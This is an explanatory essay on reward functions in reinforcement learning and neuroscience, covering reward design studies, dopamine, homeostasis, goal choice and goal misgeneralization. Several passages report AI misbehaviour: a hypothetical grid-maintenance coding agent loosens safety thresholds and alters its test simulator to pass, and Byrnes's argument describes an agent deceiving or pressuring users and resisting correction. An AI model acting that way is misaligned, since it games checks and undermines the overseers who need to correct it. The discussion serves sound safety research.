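They tested this by varying how far ahead the bird could plan. In this version, the bird could see the worm from anywhere and never needed to plan more than eight steps ahead to reach it. For each planning depth, they searched for the best mixture of rewards for eating and for novelty. At depth 0, the bird moved at random whatever its reward, so no mixture helped. At depth 8 or more, a reward for eating alone was already optimal. In between, the novelty reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

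They also returned to the bird that can see only its own square. With its best reward, it ate about 75 worms per 1,000 steps over lives of 200,000 steps, while a bird that kept track of which corridors it had checked ate about 115. Rewarding novelty thus makes up for much of the missing memory, but not all of it.

Another of their agents had a sensor that could not distinguish between two squares in a dark room. When rewarded only for eating, it kept entering the room and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward function penalized the agent for being where its model made errors. With that function, the agent took the long way round and ate 0.0895 worms per step instead of 0.0138, close to the 0.0903 of the best possible route.

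Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward separate from the designer's objective. The agent is scored on that objective, so if it already finds the highest-scoring behaviour, it cannot do better by pursuing something else. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, reached a similar conclusion about evolution. A creature that fully understood how its world works would leave the most descendants by wanting only descendants, but one without that understanding does better if it also wants food and sex.

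### Curiosity and other intrinsic rewards

Psychologists call motivation extrinsic when someone does something for a specific result, and intrinsic when they do it because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested making machines curious by defining a reward for curiosity and then using ordinary reinforcement learning. The bird's reward for novelty is a simple example.

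An experiment by Singh and colleagues shows why a designer might reward curiosity from the start instead of relying on an agent to learn that exploring leads to food. The agent lived in a grid with two boxes, and to eat, it had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before the food escaped. In one condition, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. Opening boxes never led to food during that time, so no agent could have learned the connection.

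The best of 54,000 reward functions made hunger slightly less unpleasant when a box was opening, with a reward of −0.01 instead of −0.05. Agents with this reward played with the boxes during the half of their lives before food appeared, and once it did, they could take it at nearly full speed. Agents with the best food-based reward had to start learning about boxes at that point. They also tended to wait beside one box until it closed, which took ten steps on average, although they could have reached the other box sooner.

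Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree. Eating contributes to reproductive success more directly than childhood play does, but both are only predictors of it.

Sutton advises designers to reward an agent's growing understanding of its environment. If the designer wants something else, such as a cure for a disease, this reward is included because the agent does not yet know enough to find the cure without it. The advice is then about what helps a limited learner, and a designer can be right or wrong to follow it. For example, Dyna-Q+, an agent in Sutton and Barto's textbook, receives a bonus for trying actions it has not tried for a long time, although the book elsewhere advises designers to use the reward only to specify what they want, not how to achieve it.

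### Rewards written by hand

Most designers work by trial and error rather than by systematic search. They write a reward function, train an agent, look at the result and adjust the numbers. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function this way.

To find out how well this works, Booth and colleagues used a version of the food and water grid with episodes of 200 steps. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions, leaving out those that were obviously wrong. They ranked the reward functions by how often the agents ate, then changed a setting of the learning algorithm and ranked them again. The rankings would agree if some reward functions were simply better than others, but they hardly did. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means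 no relation, the agreement between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was 0.07. For two different learning rates, it was 0.11.

One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it ate about 12,600 times in 400,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, and about 94,000 times with a discount factor of 0.8.

A reward function tuned to one algorithm may fail with another, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. We should expect something like this, because the optimal reward problem defines the best reward relative to the agent. A tuned reward can still work well when only the agent's surroundings change. Unlike Booth and colleagues, Sorg and colleagues kept the same agent and moved the reward they had tuned for the dark room to a different grid, where a strong wind blocked the short route. The agent averaged 0.078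 worms per step with that reward, compared with 0.081 with a reward tuned to the new grid and 0.034 with a reward for eating alone.

Next, they gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to produce the best agent they could. The participants chose the algorithm, its settings and the reward function. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been enough, because every algorithm on offer could learn from it. All but one participant added something more. 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water. Of the 22 who had tried several reward functions and whose rewards worked at least in the easiest placements, 68% had discarded one that did much better with some standard algorithm.

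The most common mistake was to rate how good each state seemed. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and 1 for being neither. The ranking looks sensible, but the best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 at every step. About 83% of participants reasoned this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The error is much the same as giving a per-step bonus for value, although here experts chose the rewards by hand.

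The study covers only one small task, and an hour is less time than an engineer would spend on a real product. But more time does not seem to fix the problem. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight simple checks for flaws in a reward function and applied them to published work on self-driving cars. They found flaws in nearly all the reward functions they could check. According to Booth and colleagues, every publication in that survey also reported designing its reward by trial and error.

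### Rewards written by programs

Computers can do some of this work. One approach is to try every candidate reward function, but this soon becomes impractical, as *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* points out. A later approach, by Sorg and colleagues, gradually adjusts the reward in whatever direction improves the designer's score. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) evolved small programs that calculate rewards, and found some that were easier for agents to learn from than the task's own reward.

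Language models later began to write the programs. In Eureka, a system that Nvidia and several universities presented in 2023, GPT-4 wrote code for reward functions, the system trained simulated robots on them, and GPT-4 revised the code based on the results. Its reward functions beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. People still supplied F, the measure of success for each task, and GPT-4 searched only for r.

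Automated methods usually find a good reward function first and then keep it fixed while they tune the rest of the agent. If the best reward function depends on the agent, as Booth and colleagues' results suggest, it may be better to search for both together.

### When the agent outgrows its reward

A reward function that suits a limited agent can become harmful when the agent improves. For example, the earlier agent that receives 6 for moving from A to B might also be able to go back from B to A for a reward of 0. If it looks only one step ahead, it still finishes, because at B it compares 10 for finishing with 0 for going back. A far-sighted agent with γ = 0.9 can get 6 + 0.9 × 10 = 15 by going to B and finishing. But going back and forth forever earns it 6 at every second step, for a discounted total of 6/(1 − 0.81), or about 31.6. It therefore never finishes and the designer gets nothing,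 whereas with the original rewards it would have finished.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that very capable agents can do far worse than waste effort. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on keeping outages rare and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. Both changes raise its reward and make a catastrophic blackout more likely. An incompetent agent would be unlikely to cause such damage, because people would reject its code.

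A designer who foresees this particular trick can penalize it. The difficulty is that there may be too many tricks to list. Marklund and colleagues make this precise with a theorem about how much information a designer has to put into a reward function that depends only on outcomes:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D(V, ε)

Here V is the lowest performance that counts as safe, and ε is roughly the performance of a capable agent that maximizes a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probabilities are, in this case V and ε. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these averages. If V is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.3 million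 bits.

The division by p arises because describing one safe outcome isn't enough. The agent may be unable to reach it, so the designer must in effect supply a long list of alternatives. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. It treats the desirability of each outcome as independent of every other, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next. A second version groups outcomes into clusters whose members are equally good or bad, but it still treats the clusters as independent of one another. People's preferences are much more regular than either version assumes, and a reward function that captured the regularities might need far less information. The theorem also assumes that the agent maximizes its reward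 perfectly and that the designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that many current systems stop learning before release and do not explicitly maximize anything afterwards.

But they also prove that however little information the designer can supply, some reward function improves on doing nothing useful, provided the agent pursues it weakly enough. In practice, developers limit the pursuit by stopping training early or penalizing an agent for straying too far from its original behaviour. An agent limited in this way also achieves less.

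### Letting users adjust the reward

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Sutton propose to keep changing the reward. They want agents to learn mainly from the measured results of their actions, instead of from people's judgements of those actions beforehand. For a user who wants to get fit, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. For a user who wants to learn Spanish, it might be an exam result. A neural network trained on the user's feedback would select and combine the measurements. If the agent began to pursue the numbers in a way that worried people, their feedback would change the reward.

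This resembles the optimal reward problem, with the user's satisfaction as the outer measure and the combination of measurements as the reward. It drops one of the assumptions behind Marklund and colleagues' theorem, because the designer no longer has to get the reward right in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest continual updating as a possible remedy, but leave open whether it would prevent a catastrophe.

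In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), an essay with the same title as Glukhov's later paper, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes how hard it can be to find a suitable reward. He imagines designing a songbird's brain. If better singing earns more reward, a bad singer has little reason to practise, although it needs practice most. If worse singing earns more reward, the bird has no reason to improve. Rewarding improvement doesn't work either, because a bird that improves very slowly would give up. Byrnes's solution, which he says evolution also found, is to use two rewards. The part of the brain that controls the song gets more reward for singing well, and the part that decides how to spend the day gets more for practising when the song is bad.

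In his 2025 reply to Silver and Sutton, Byrnes argues that their essay does not solve the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to want what people want it to want. In his view, the whole problem lies in choosing the reward function, which the essay covers only briefly. A measurement such as the number of steps walked is easy to raise in ways that do nothing for fitness. User feedback is meant to correct this, but a capable agent can also influence the feedback by deceiving or pressuring the user. It also has a reason to prevent any correction that it expects to reduce its reward.

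The comparison with evolution supports Byrnes here. An agent that talks to a user every day could persuade the user to be satisfied, whereas an animal can't increase its number of descendants through persuasion. Silver and Sutton's best reply is that people already manage one another by setting targets and revising them when someone games them. That works when the gaming is visible and slow enough to correct, as it would be with a fitness coach. It's less reassuring for an agent that runs an electricity grid, because a blackout may be the first sign of trouble.

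### Moving the choice up a level

A defender of Sutton's remark can accept all of these results. Each experiment ranks reward functions by a measure chosen in advance, such as worms eaten or steps survived. Singh and colleagues put almost no restrictions on the fitness function, and say they could just as well have counted offspring as meals. If they had wanted the bird to stay in one corridor, the reward for eating alone would have beaten the reward for novelty. So the theory allows any outer measure, just as ordinary reinforcement learning allows any reward function, and the free choice has only moved from the reward to the measure.

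Under this defence, the first reading of "arbitrary" still holds but the third does not. Once the objective, the agent and the environments are fixed, some reward functions work better than others as a matter of fact, and designers often choose the wrong one. The outer measure can also be wrong. The electricity company wants few outages because its customers need power, so a count of outages that ignores how long they last would be a bad measure, whatever reward the agent receives. Such mistakes are possible as long as there is some further purpose to judge the measure by.

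Evolution is an unusual case because nobody chose its outer measure, reproductive success. Genes that leave more copies of themselves become more common. The rewards that result can be good or bad at producing descendants, even though no designer wanted descendants.

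## Primary rewards in animals and people

Animals' rewards come from natural selection and aren't written down anywhere, so researchers have to infer them from behaviour, brain activity and physiology. An animal's reward function is less settled than a chess program's. The reward an animal gets from food or salt varies with the state of its body, and people can learn from abstract pictures that matter only because someone has labelled them a goal.

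### Primary and secondary reinforcers

A reinforcer is an outcome that makes an animal more likely to repeat what it has just done. Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*, define primary rewards as those that satisfy basic bodily needs, such as food and water. Secondary rewards, such as money or points, get their value from learned associations with primary ones.

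In reinforcement learning terms, a primary reinforcer is a reward, and a secondary reinforcer is a state with a high value. Suppose a light always comes on shortly before food arrives. The light is not itself a reward, but it raises the animal's prediction of food, and that rise reinforces any action that turned the light on. If the food stops coming, the light gradually loses its effect.

Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace these ideas to Ivan Pavlov's work on conditioning. They also describe an experiment in which Leon Kamin first taught rats that one cue predicted an outcome, then presented a second cue together with the first. The rats learned nothing about the second cue, although it too came just before the outcome. They already expected the outcome, so there was no prediction error to learn from.

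### Dopamine and prediction errors

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that many dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like the temporal-difference (TD) error. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, between 55% and 80% of the recorded neurons fired more at an unexpected reward or at a cue that predicted reward. The same neurons did not change their firing when a fully expected reward arrived, and they fired less when it did not arrive.

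The formula for the TD error gives the same pattern. Suppose a drop of juice has a reward of 1 and no further reward follows. If the monkey doesn't expect the juice, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Once the monkey has learned to expect the juice after a cue, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 when the juice comes and 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 when it doesn't.

Later experiments tested whether dopamine causes learning. In a version of Kamin's experiment, researchers stimulated rats' dopamine neurons when the outcome was fully expected, and the rats did learn about the second cue. Inhibiting the neurons had the effect of a negative prediction error.

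The match is not perfect. Some dopamine neurons don't show this pattern, and dopamine can rise steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine release in rats also tracked errors in predicting cues that had no value. *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* (Gershman, Assad and colleagues, 2024) calls the original account "probably too simple". The commentary *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) argues that newer results support the original account once researchers consider what the animal believes about the task.

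Even if dopamine activity matched the TD error perfectly, that would not explain where the reward comes from, because the reward, R, is an input to the TD error formula. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine activity in rats fell below normal when they tasted a salty solution. After the rats had lost sodium, the same taste produced larger peaks in activity than sugar had. So R cannot depend on the taste alone.

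### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, point out a circularity in theories of conditioning. These theories explain behaviour by saying that animals seek reward, but often define reward as whatever animals seek. Keramati and Gutkin define it by the body instead. The body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar close to certain levels, called set points. If H is the list of current levels hᵢ, and hᵢ* is the set point for each, the animal's drive is its distance from the set points:

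D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

An outcome that changes the levels by K earns a reward equal to the reduction in drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

With m = n = 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose a meal supplies 4 units of food and no water:

| Short of food by | Short of water by | Drive before the meal | Drive after | Reward for the meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
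| 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same meal can be a reward or a punishment, depending on the day. Thirst halves the meal's value to a hungry animal, which fits evidence that one strong need weakens the appeal of things that serve another. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1 so that small portions are also more rewarding when the animal is hungrier. With n = 4 and m = 2, for example, 2 units of food give a reward of 12 if the animal is short by 4 units, but only 4 if it is short by 2.

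They also prove that an animal that maximizes these rewards keeps its body as close to the set points as it can, provided it discounts the future. With separate time steps, the proof takes one line. If D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives at successive moments, the return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal cannot change D₀, so it maximizes its return by minimizing the discounted sum of later drives. If γ is 1, the intermediate drives cancel, as the potentials do in potential-based shaping, and the return depends only on the first and last drives. An animal could then starve for a week without lowering its return, as long as it ate at the end. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards.

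Animals can act before a need such as hunger or cold arises. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. The animals had learned to warm themselves in advance, when their temperature was normal and there was no drive to reduce. In the model, warming up early has value because it prevents a larger punishment later.

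So the reward for food varies, but the reward function can still be fixed if the state includes the body. Only the state then changes from day to day. Sutton and Barto already count the body as part of the environment in their textbook, so this reply is consistent with the theory.

That reply is easy to make here, because researchers can measure temperature or blood sugar without looking at what the animal prefers. The formula also makes predictions that could easily prove wrong. A large enough portion should be punishing even to a slightly hungry animal, whereas in several earlier models reward grows with the size of the portion. An animal offered one outcome that helps its internal balance and another that disturbs it should take the helpful one first. But m, n and the set points are adjustable, and a researcher who inferred them from the choices they were meant to explain would be reasoning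 in a circle again.

### Sweetness and calories

Feeding an animal through a vein reduces its hunger as much as eating does, but Keramati and Gutkin report that animals do not find intravenous food rewarding. The same is sometimes true of food delivered straight to the stomach. Conversely, animals want saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories.

In an experiment with thirsty animals, the taste of water reinforced pecking, but the total amount that reached the body determined when they stopped. The animals first learned to peck a green key for a drink. Then that key stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water either to the mouth or through a tube to the stomach. Only the animals that got water in the mouth started pecking the yellow key. When experimenters divided the water between the two routes, the animals stopped after the same total, however much of it they had tasted.

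Keramati and Gutkin therefore revise their formula so that the brain calculates reward from K̂, an estimate, based on taste and smell, of how much the food will change the body's internal state. The actual change is K. Saccharin is rewarding because its sweetness makes the estimate too high.

But an estimate of what will follow sounds more like a value than a reward. Sweetness may be the reward, or it may only predict the reward, which is nourishment. Suppose the reward is worth 1 in either case and γ = 1. If sweetness is the reward, an unexpected taste of sugar produces a TD error of 1, and the calories that follow produce an error of 0. If nourishment is the reward and the animal has learned that sweetness predicts it, the taste still produces an error of 1, because the predicted value rises from 0 to 1. The calories then arrive as expected and produce an error of 0. Dopamine recordings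 would therefore look the same in both cases. A medal is more clearly valuable for what it brings, but even then some of the pleasure may come from the medal itself.

Saccharin can help distinguish the two explanations. If sweetness is only a learned prediction of calories, each taste without calories should be followed by an error of −1, and the animal should gradually lose interest. Keramati and Gutkin allow that the prediction may come from evolution instead of learning. An inherited prediction that experience never corrects would keep reinforcing behaviour, and it would be hard to explain why it isn't a reward.

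A fixed reward function can cover these findings if the state includes taste, but this makes the theory harder to test. If taste and nourishment can both be rewarding, in any proportion, the theory fits both animals that prefer saccharin and animals that prefer calories. Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, T, for very tasty food, independent of need. Their simulated animals then eat past the set point, as people with an eating disorder may do. Separate evidence from brain chemistry supports such a bonus, but without that evidence, T would do little more than restate that people overeat.

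### The salt experiment

Animals can also respond to a new bodily need before they have learned anything about it. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) showed 12 rats a lever that slid out of the wall just before a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea entered their mouths. A different lever came before sugar water, and a third was paired with neither. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

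Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with drugs that produce the signals of a severe salt shortage, which these rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats approached it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pressed it down over ten times as much as on any earlier day, although they had always found the salty water disgusting. They treated the other two levers as before. After the rats had free access to salt for several days, the salt lever lost some of its attraction.

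Unlike the rats, an agent that stores only values, as in ordinary TD learning, would have had a negative estimate for the salt lever and would have kept avoiding the lever until it tasted the salt again and found it good. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the rats must have learned which taste the lever predicted, not just how bad that taste was, and then combined this with the current state of their bodies. The successor representation similarly separates where an action leads from how good that place is.

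Food works this way too. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that feeding rats until they were full quickly reduced the dopamine released by a food cue, without any new pairing of cue and food. But stored values sometimes persist. Dayan and Berridge describe experiments in which an animal, after long training, kept working for a food that had become worthless to it. Robinson and Berridge also note earlier studies in which rats short of salt performed actions that had once produced it only after they had tasted it again. A sudden change in a reward's value can therefore alter some of an animal's behaviour at once and leave the rest unchanged.

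A defender of fixed rewards can say that rats are born with a reward function in which intense saltiness is bad for a healthy rat and good for one that lacks salt, so the injections changed only the rats' state. This fits the result and may well be true, but it doesn't fully explain the result. The rats had never been short of salt with the lever in view, so a TD learner would have had no useful estimate of that state's value. The defender still has to explain how a rat can use a part of its reward function that it has never experienced.

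Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, offer one explanation. In their model, the brain learns a separate value for each kind of reward, such as food, water or salt, and adds them up using weights that reflect current needs:

V(s) = Σᵢ mᵢVᵢ(s)

Suppose the lever predicts 1 unit of salt and nothing else. If the weight on salt is −5, the lever's value is −5. When a shortage changes the weight to 5, the value becomes 5 immediately, with no further learning.

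This version of the reply is testable because it implies that different dopamine neurons should respond to different kinds of reward. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 neurons from a monkey that received juice or banana, and found that some responded more to cues for food and others more to cues for juice. They call the test preliminary because it used data from only one animal. They also leave open how many kinds of reward there are, and the model would fit any preference if a theorist could add a new kind whenever an animal showed an unexpected one.

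### Rewards that depend on a goal

Molinaro and Collins argue that people have a third class of rewards, which depend on what someone is currently trying to achieve rather than on bodily needs or learned associations. They asked students to learn by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks of trials, a correct answer earned the message "+1". In others, each trial began with two abstract images, one of them labelled as the goal, and a correct answer produced the goal image. The images had no value outside the experiment, and students had to remember which one was the goal to learn from the feedback.

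The students learned from the images, but less well than from points. In the first experiment (54 students analyzed), each block had one to four image pairs. Learning got worse with each added pair, even though only one pair mattered on any trial. The students had not simply failed to recognize the goals, because they were equally accurate in all blocks when separately asked to press a key to "collect" each goal image.

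A second experiment, with 51 students in the analysis, used eight figures that differed in shape, colour and fill. In some blocks one feature was enough to identify the goals; for example, all the filled figures might be goals. In others the students had to consider all three features. Every goal appeared equally often in both kinds of block, but the students learned the keys better when there was a simple rule. Molinaro and Collins think that people compress a list of goals into such a rule and store it in long-term memory, which frees working memory for the task. Students also tended to learn better in the condition where they collected goal images faster. This is only a correlation, and good learners may have been faster because they expected to be right.

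Here too, a single reward function fits the results if the state includes the current goal. The function could give 1 when the outcome matches the goal and 0 otherwise. Or perhaps the students already found doing well rewarding, and the images only told them whether they had done well.

Neither version predicts the main findings. The reward for a correct answer is the same whether there is one pair or four, and whether the rule is simple or complicated, so the differences in learning have to come from the effort of working out what counts as a reward. A defender of fixed rewards can accept this, because it is a claim about memory. The bigger problem is that "people are rewarded for reaching their current goal" is compatible with any goal, so it can't be tested without specifying which goals people will adopt. In these experiments, the instructions specified the goal.

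### Agents that choose their own goals

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes a rule for how an agent might choose. Once it has picked a goal, such as reaching a certain place, its reward is 1 in that place and 0 elsewhere, and it learns values in the usual way. To pick the goal, it uses a second, higher-order value function that depends on what it has learned so far. Gershman's candidate is the expected prediction error, the discounted sum of the TD errors the agent can expect while pursuing a goal g:

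U_g(s) = V_g(s) − V̂_g(s)

Here V_g is the true value of pursuing the goal, and V̂_g is the agent's current estimate. The formula is simple because each TD error equals the reward plus a shaping term with V̂_g as the potential, and the intermediate terms cancel as long as the estimate stays fixed.

Suppose a child is choosing between puzzles, and each puzzle's score is its expected prediction error, which is its true value minus her estimate of it. A puzzle she has mastered, with a true value and an estimate of 0.9, scores 0. A puzzle that is impossible for her also scores 0, because both numbers are 0. A new puzzle with a true value of 0.6 and an estimate of 0.2 scores 0.4, so she picks that one. As she learns to solve it, her estimate rises to the true value, the score falls to 0, and she moves on. Her starting estimate is a constant while she works on a puzzle, so it affects which puzzle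 she should choose but not how she should solve it. She also needs a way to predict where she will do better than she expects, and Gershman has not yet turned the proposal into a practical algorithm.

Some of Gershman's evidence comes from experiments with four- and five-year-olds. Researchers attached pencils to a wall, some within easy reach and others so high that the children had to jump for them. Most children took a low pencil when told to get one, but they tended to jump for the high ones when invited to play a game to get one. Adults do similar things. Gershman mentions a man who holds the record for visiting the most pubs, with 46,495. Such people choose goals that serve no obvious purpose and then pursue them efficiently.

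#### A reward at another level

Formally, the higher-order function is another reward function. Gershman concedes that any agent of this kind can be redescribed as an ordinary agent with a larger state space. The state then includes the agent's current goal and its estimates, choosing a goal is one of its actions, and the prediction error is its reward. The agent chooses its goals but not the standard it uses to choose them. It could use a third function to choose that standard, but however many functions were added, it would not have chosen the last one.

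Gershman writes that any higher-order function is as good as any other "in the narrow technical sense", which is the first reading of "arbitrary" applied to the choice of goals. But he gives reasons to prefer some over others. For example, an agent should try many goals, and it should not be able to satisfy itself by deciding that everything is rewarding. Expected prediction error meets the second requirement, because an agent that found every state rewarding would come to expect the reward, and its prediction errors would fall to 0.

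The redescription changes what counts as the environment. Solving a puzzle earns the child a lot the first time and nothing once she fully expects to succeed, so her reward depends on her own learning. To keep the reward function fixed, we have to treat her memory, like her body, as part of the environment. But the agent is not supposed to control its own rewards, and one that learned slowly on purpose could go on surprising itself. Gershman answers that slow learning would reduce the ordinary value the agent obtains. This works only if the agent also gives some weight to that value, and he does suggest a mixture of the two:

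αV_g(s) + (1 − α)U_g(s)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, makes the proposal harder to refute. If only expected prediction error mattered, people would lose interest in what they had mastered. Many people happily replay a favourite game, but a higher α would account for that. The estimates are just as flexible. Gershman explains why people avoid bad news about their health or intelligence by supposing that their estimates are too high, so they expect disappointment. Pigeons will give up half their food for a light that signals early whether food is coming, and he explains this by supposing that their estimates are too low. Both explanations may be right, but to test them, researchers would have to measure the estimates separately from the choices.

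Even so, the two-level account rules out more than its one-level translation does. An agent that picks a goal and then plans only for it may stick with that goal after a better one appears, and people do this in experiments. A single reward function over a large enough state could produce the same persistence, for instance by penalizing every change of goal, but the idea of a fixed reward function gives no reason to expect it.

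## Whether a trained agent takes the reward as its goal

A reward function defines the goal of a training problem, but not necessarily the goal of the agent that training produces. That agent may pursue the reward or something that usually accompanied it, or it may have nothing that deserves to be called a goal. To find out which, we have to look at how training changes an agent and at what the agent does when the reward is separated from the things that usually accompany it.

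### How reward changes a policy

In the snack example, an agent in state A can take a snack for a return of 5 or go on for a return of 9. Suppose its whole policy is a single adjustable number, θ, and it goes on with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

After each run, the policy-gradient method REINFORCE changes θ as follows:

θ ← θ + η × G × (slope of the log-probability of the action taken)

Here η is a step size, G is the return, and the slope is the rate at which the logarithm of the action's probability rises with θ. The slope is 1 − p for going on and −p for the snack.

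Suppose η is 0.1 and θ starts at 0, so the agent goes on half the time. If the agent goes on, θ changes by 0.1 × 9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the probability of going on rises to 61%. If it takes the snack, θ changes by 0.1 × 5 × (−0.5) = −0.25, and the probability of going on falls to 44%. Whichever action the agent takes becomes more likely, but going on changes θ more, so θ tends to rise over many runs.

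The return appears in this formula only as a multiplier, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the step size. Suppose θ reaches 3, so that the agent goes on 95% of the time. If the designer stops the training and then cuts the final reward to 0, the agent will still go on 95% of the time, because its policy consists of the number 3 and contains no record that finishing once earned a reward of 10.

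Language models learn from rewards in much the same way. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) writes the aim of such training as maximizing J(θ) = E[r(x, y)], the average reward for a response y to a prompt x. Each update moves the model's parameters θ in the direction that raises J. The training procedure is therefore designed to maximize reward, and it does this by changing the model. A large network may come to represent the reward internally if that helps it score well, but the update does not require this.

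### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner used this fact to argue that reinforcement learning will not generally produce agents that care mainly about reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. For example, a person like this would rather have the brain's reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza.

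Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. While the robot does this, its network is processing information about trash and cans, so the button presses strengthen its tendency to notice trash and pick it up. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes, and that it could press the button itself. But training has never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses. A robot that cares about tidying would also foresee that pressing the button would train it to keep pressing the button and leave the trash on the floor.

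Some learning algorithms provably converge to the policy with the most reward, assuming the agent tries everything often enough. Turner points out that an algorithm with this guarantee would force a person to become addicted to any sufficiently rewarding drug, even one on the other side of the world. Real agents avoid some experiences and never learn how rewarding they are, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

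He also argues that reward does not measure how good an outcome is, and is better understood as a schedule for strengthening certain ways of thinking. Potential-based shaping supports this view, since it can give a reward of −4 for a snack that the designer values at 5 and still teach the right behaviour. Bowling and colleagues proved that a designer can nevertheless choose rewards that express preferences, but training still uses those rewards only to change the agent.

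The argument is weaker for agents that plan. Such an agent can learn to predict the reward for each action and choose the plan with the highest predicted total. If it learned that finishing had become worthless, it would switch to the snack at once, unlike the agent whose policy is the number 3. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, plans this way. Turner accepts that AIXI would maximize its reward signal no matter the consequences, but he knows of no real training method that approaches it. In 2023 he added a note that the essay is about policy-gradient methods that don't learn a model of the environment.

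Even a planner may not aim for the reward signal itself, because its predictions depend on its experience. Each time the trash robot received a reward, trash had just landed in the can and someone had just pressed the button. Its predictor could therefore give high scores to plans for tidying, plans for getting the button pressed, or both.

Another objection is that training selects for reward. Developers also compare methods and models by their scores and keep the best, so they are optimizing for reward even if the agent is not. Turner replies that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only at a goal square, and that square is the only red thing in the environment, training selects just as strongly for reaching red things. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but people mostly care about other things.

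This reply shows that selection alone does not determine what an agent will care about. How reassuring this is depends on what else accompanies reward in training. Many things may accompany it in a single game, but if a model trains on thousands of different tasks, reward may be one of the few things they have in common. Turner acknowledges that a broad mixture of tasks could reinforce thinking about reward repeatedly, but the skills specific to each task only occasionally.

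### A correct reward and a different goal

The standard example of an agent that learned something other than its reward comes from the video game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to run through levels full of obstacles and enemies. It received a reward of 10 for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

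The reward function correctly rewarded the agent for getting the coin, which is what the designers wanted. But in the training levels, a reward for reaching the right-hand end would have led to the same behaviour. An observer who infers a reward function from behaviour faces the same ambiguity, and here the agent resolved it in a way its designers did not intend. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to use them for a different goal.

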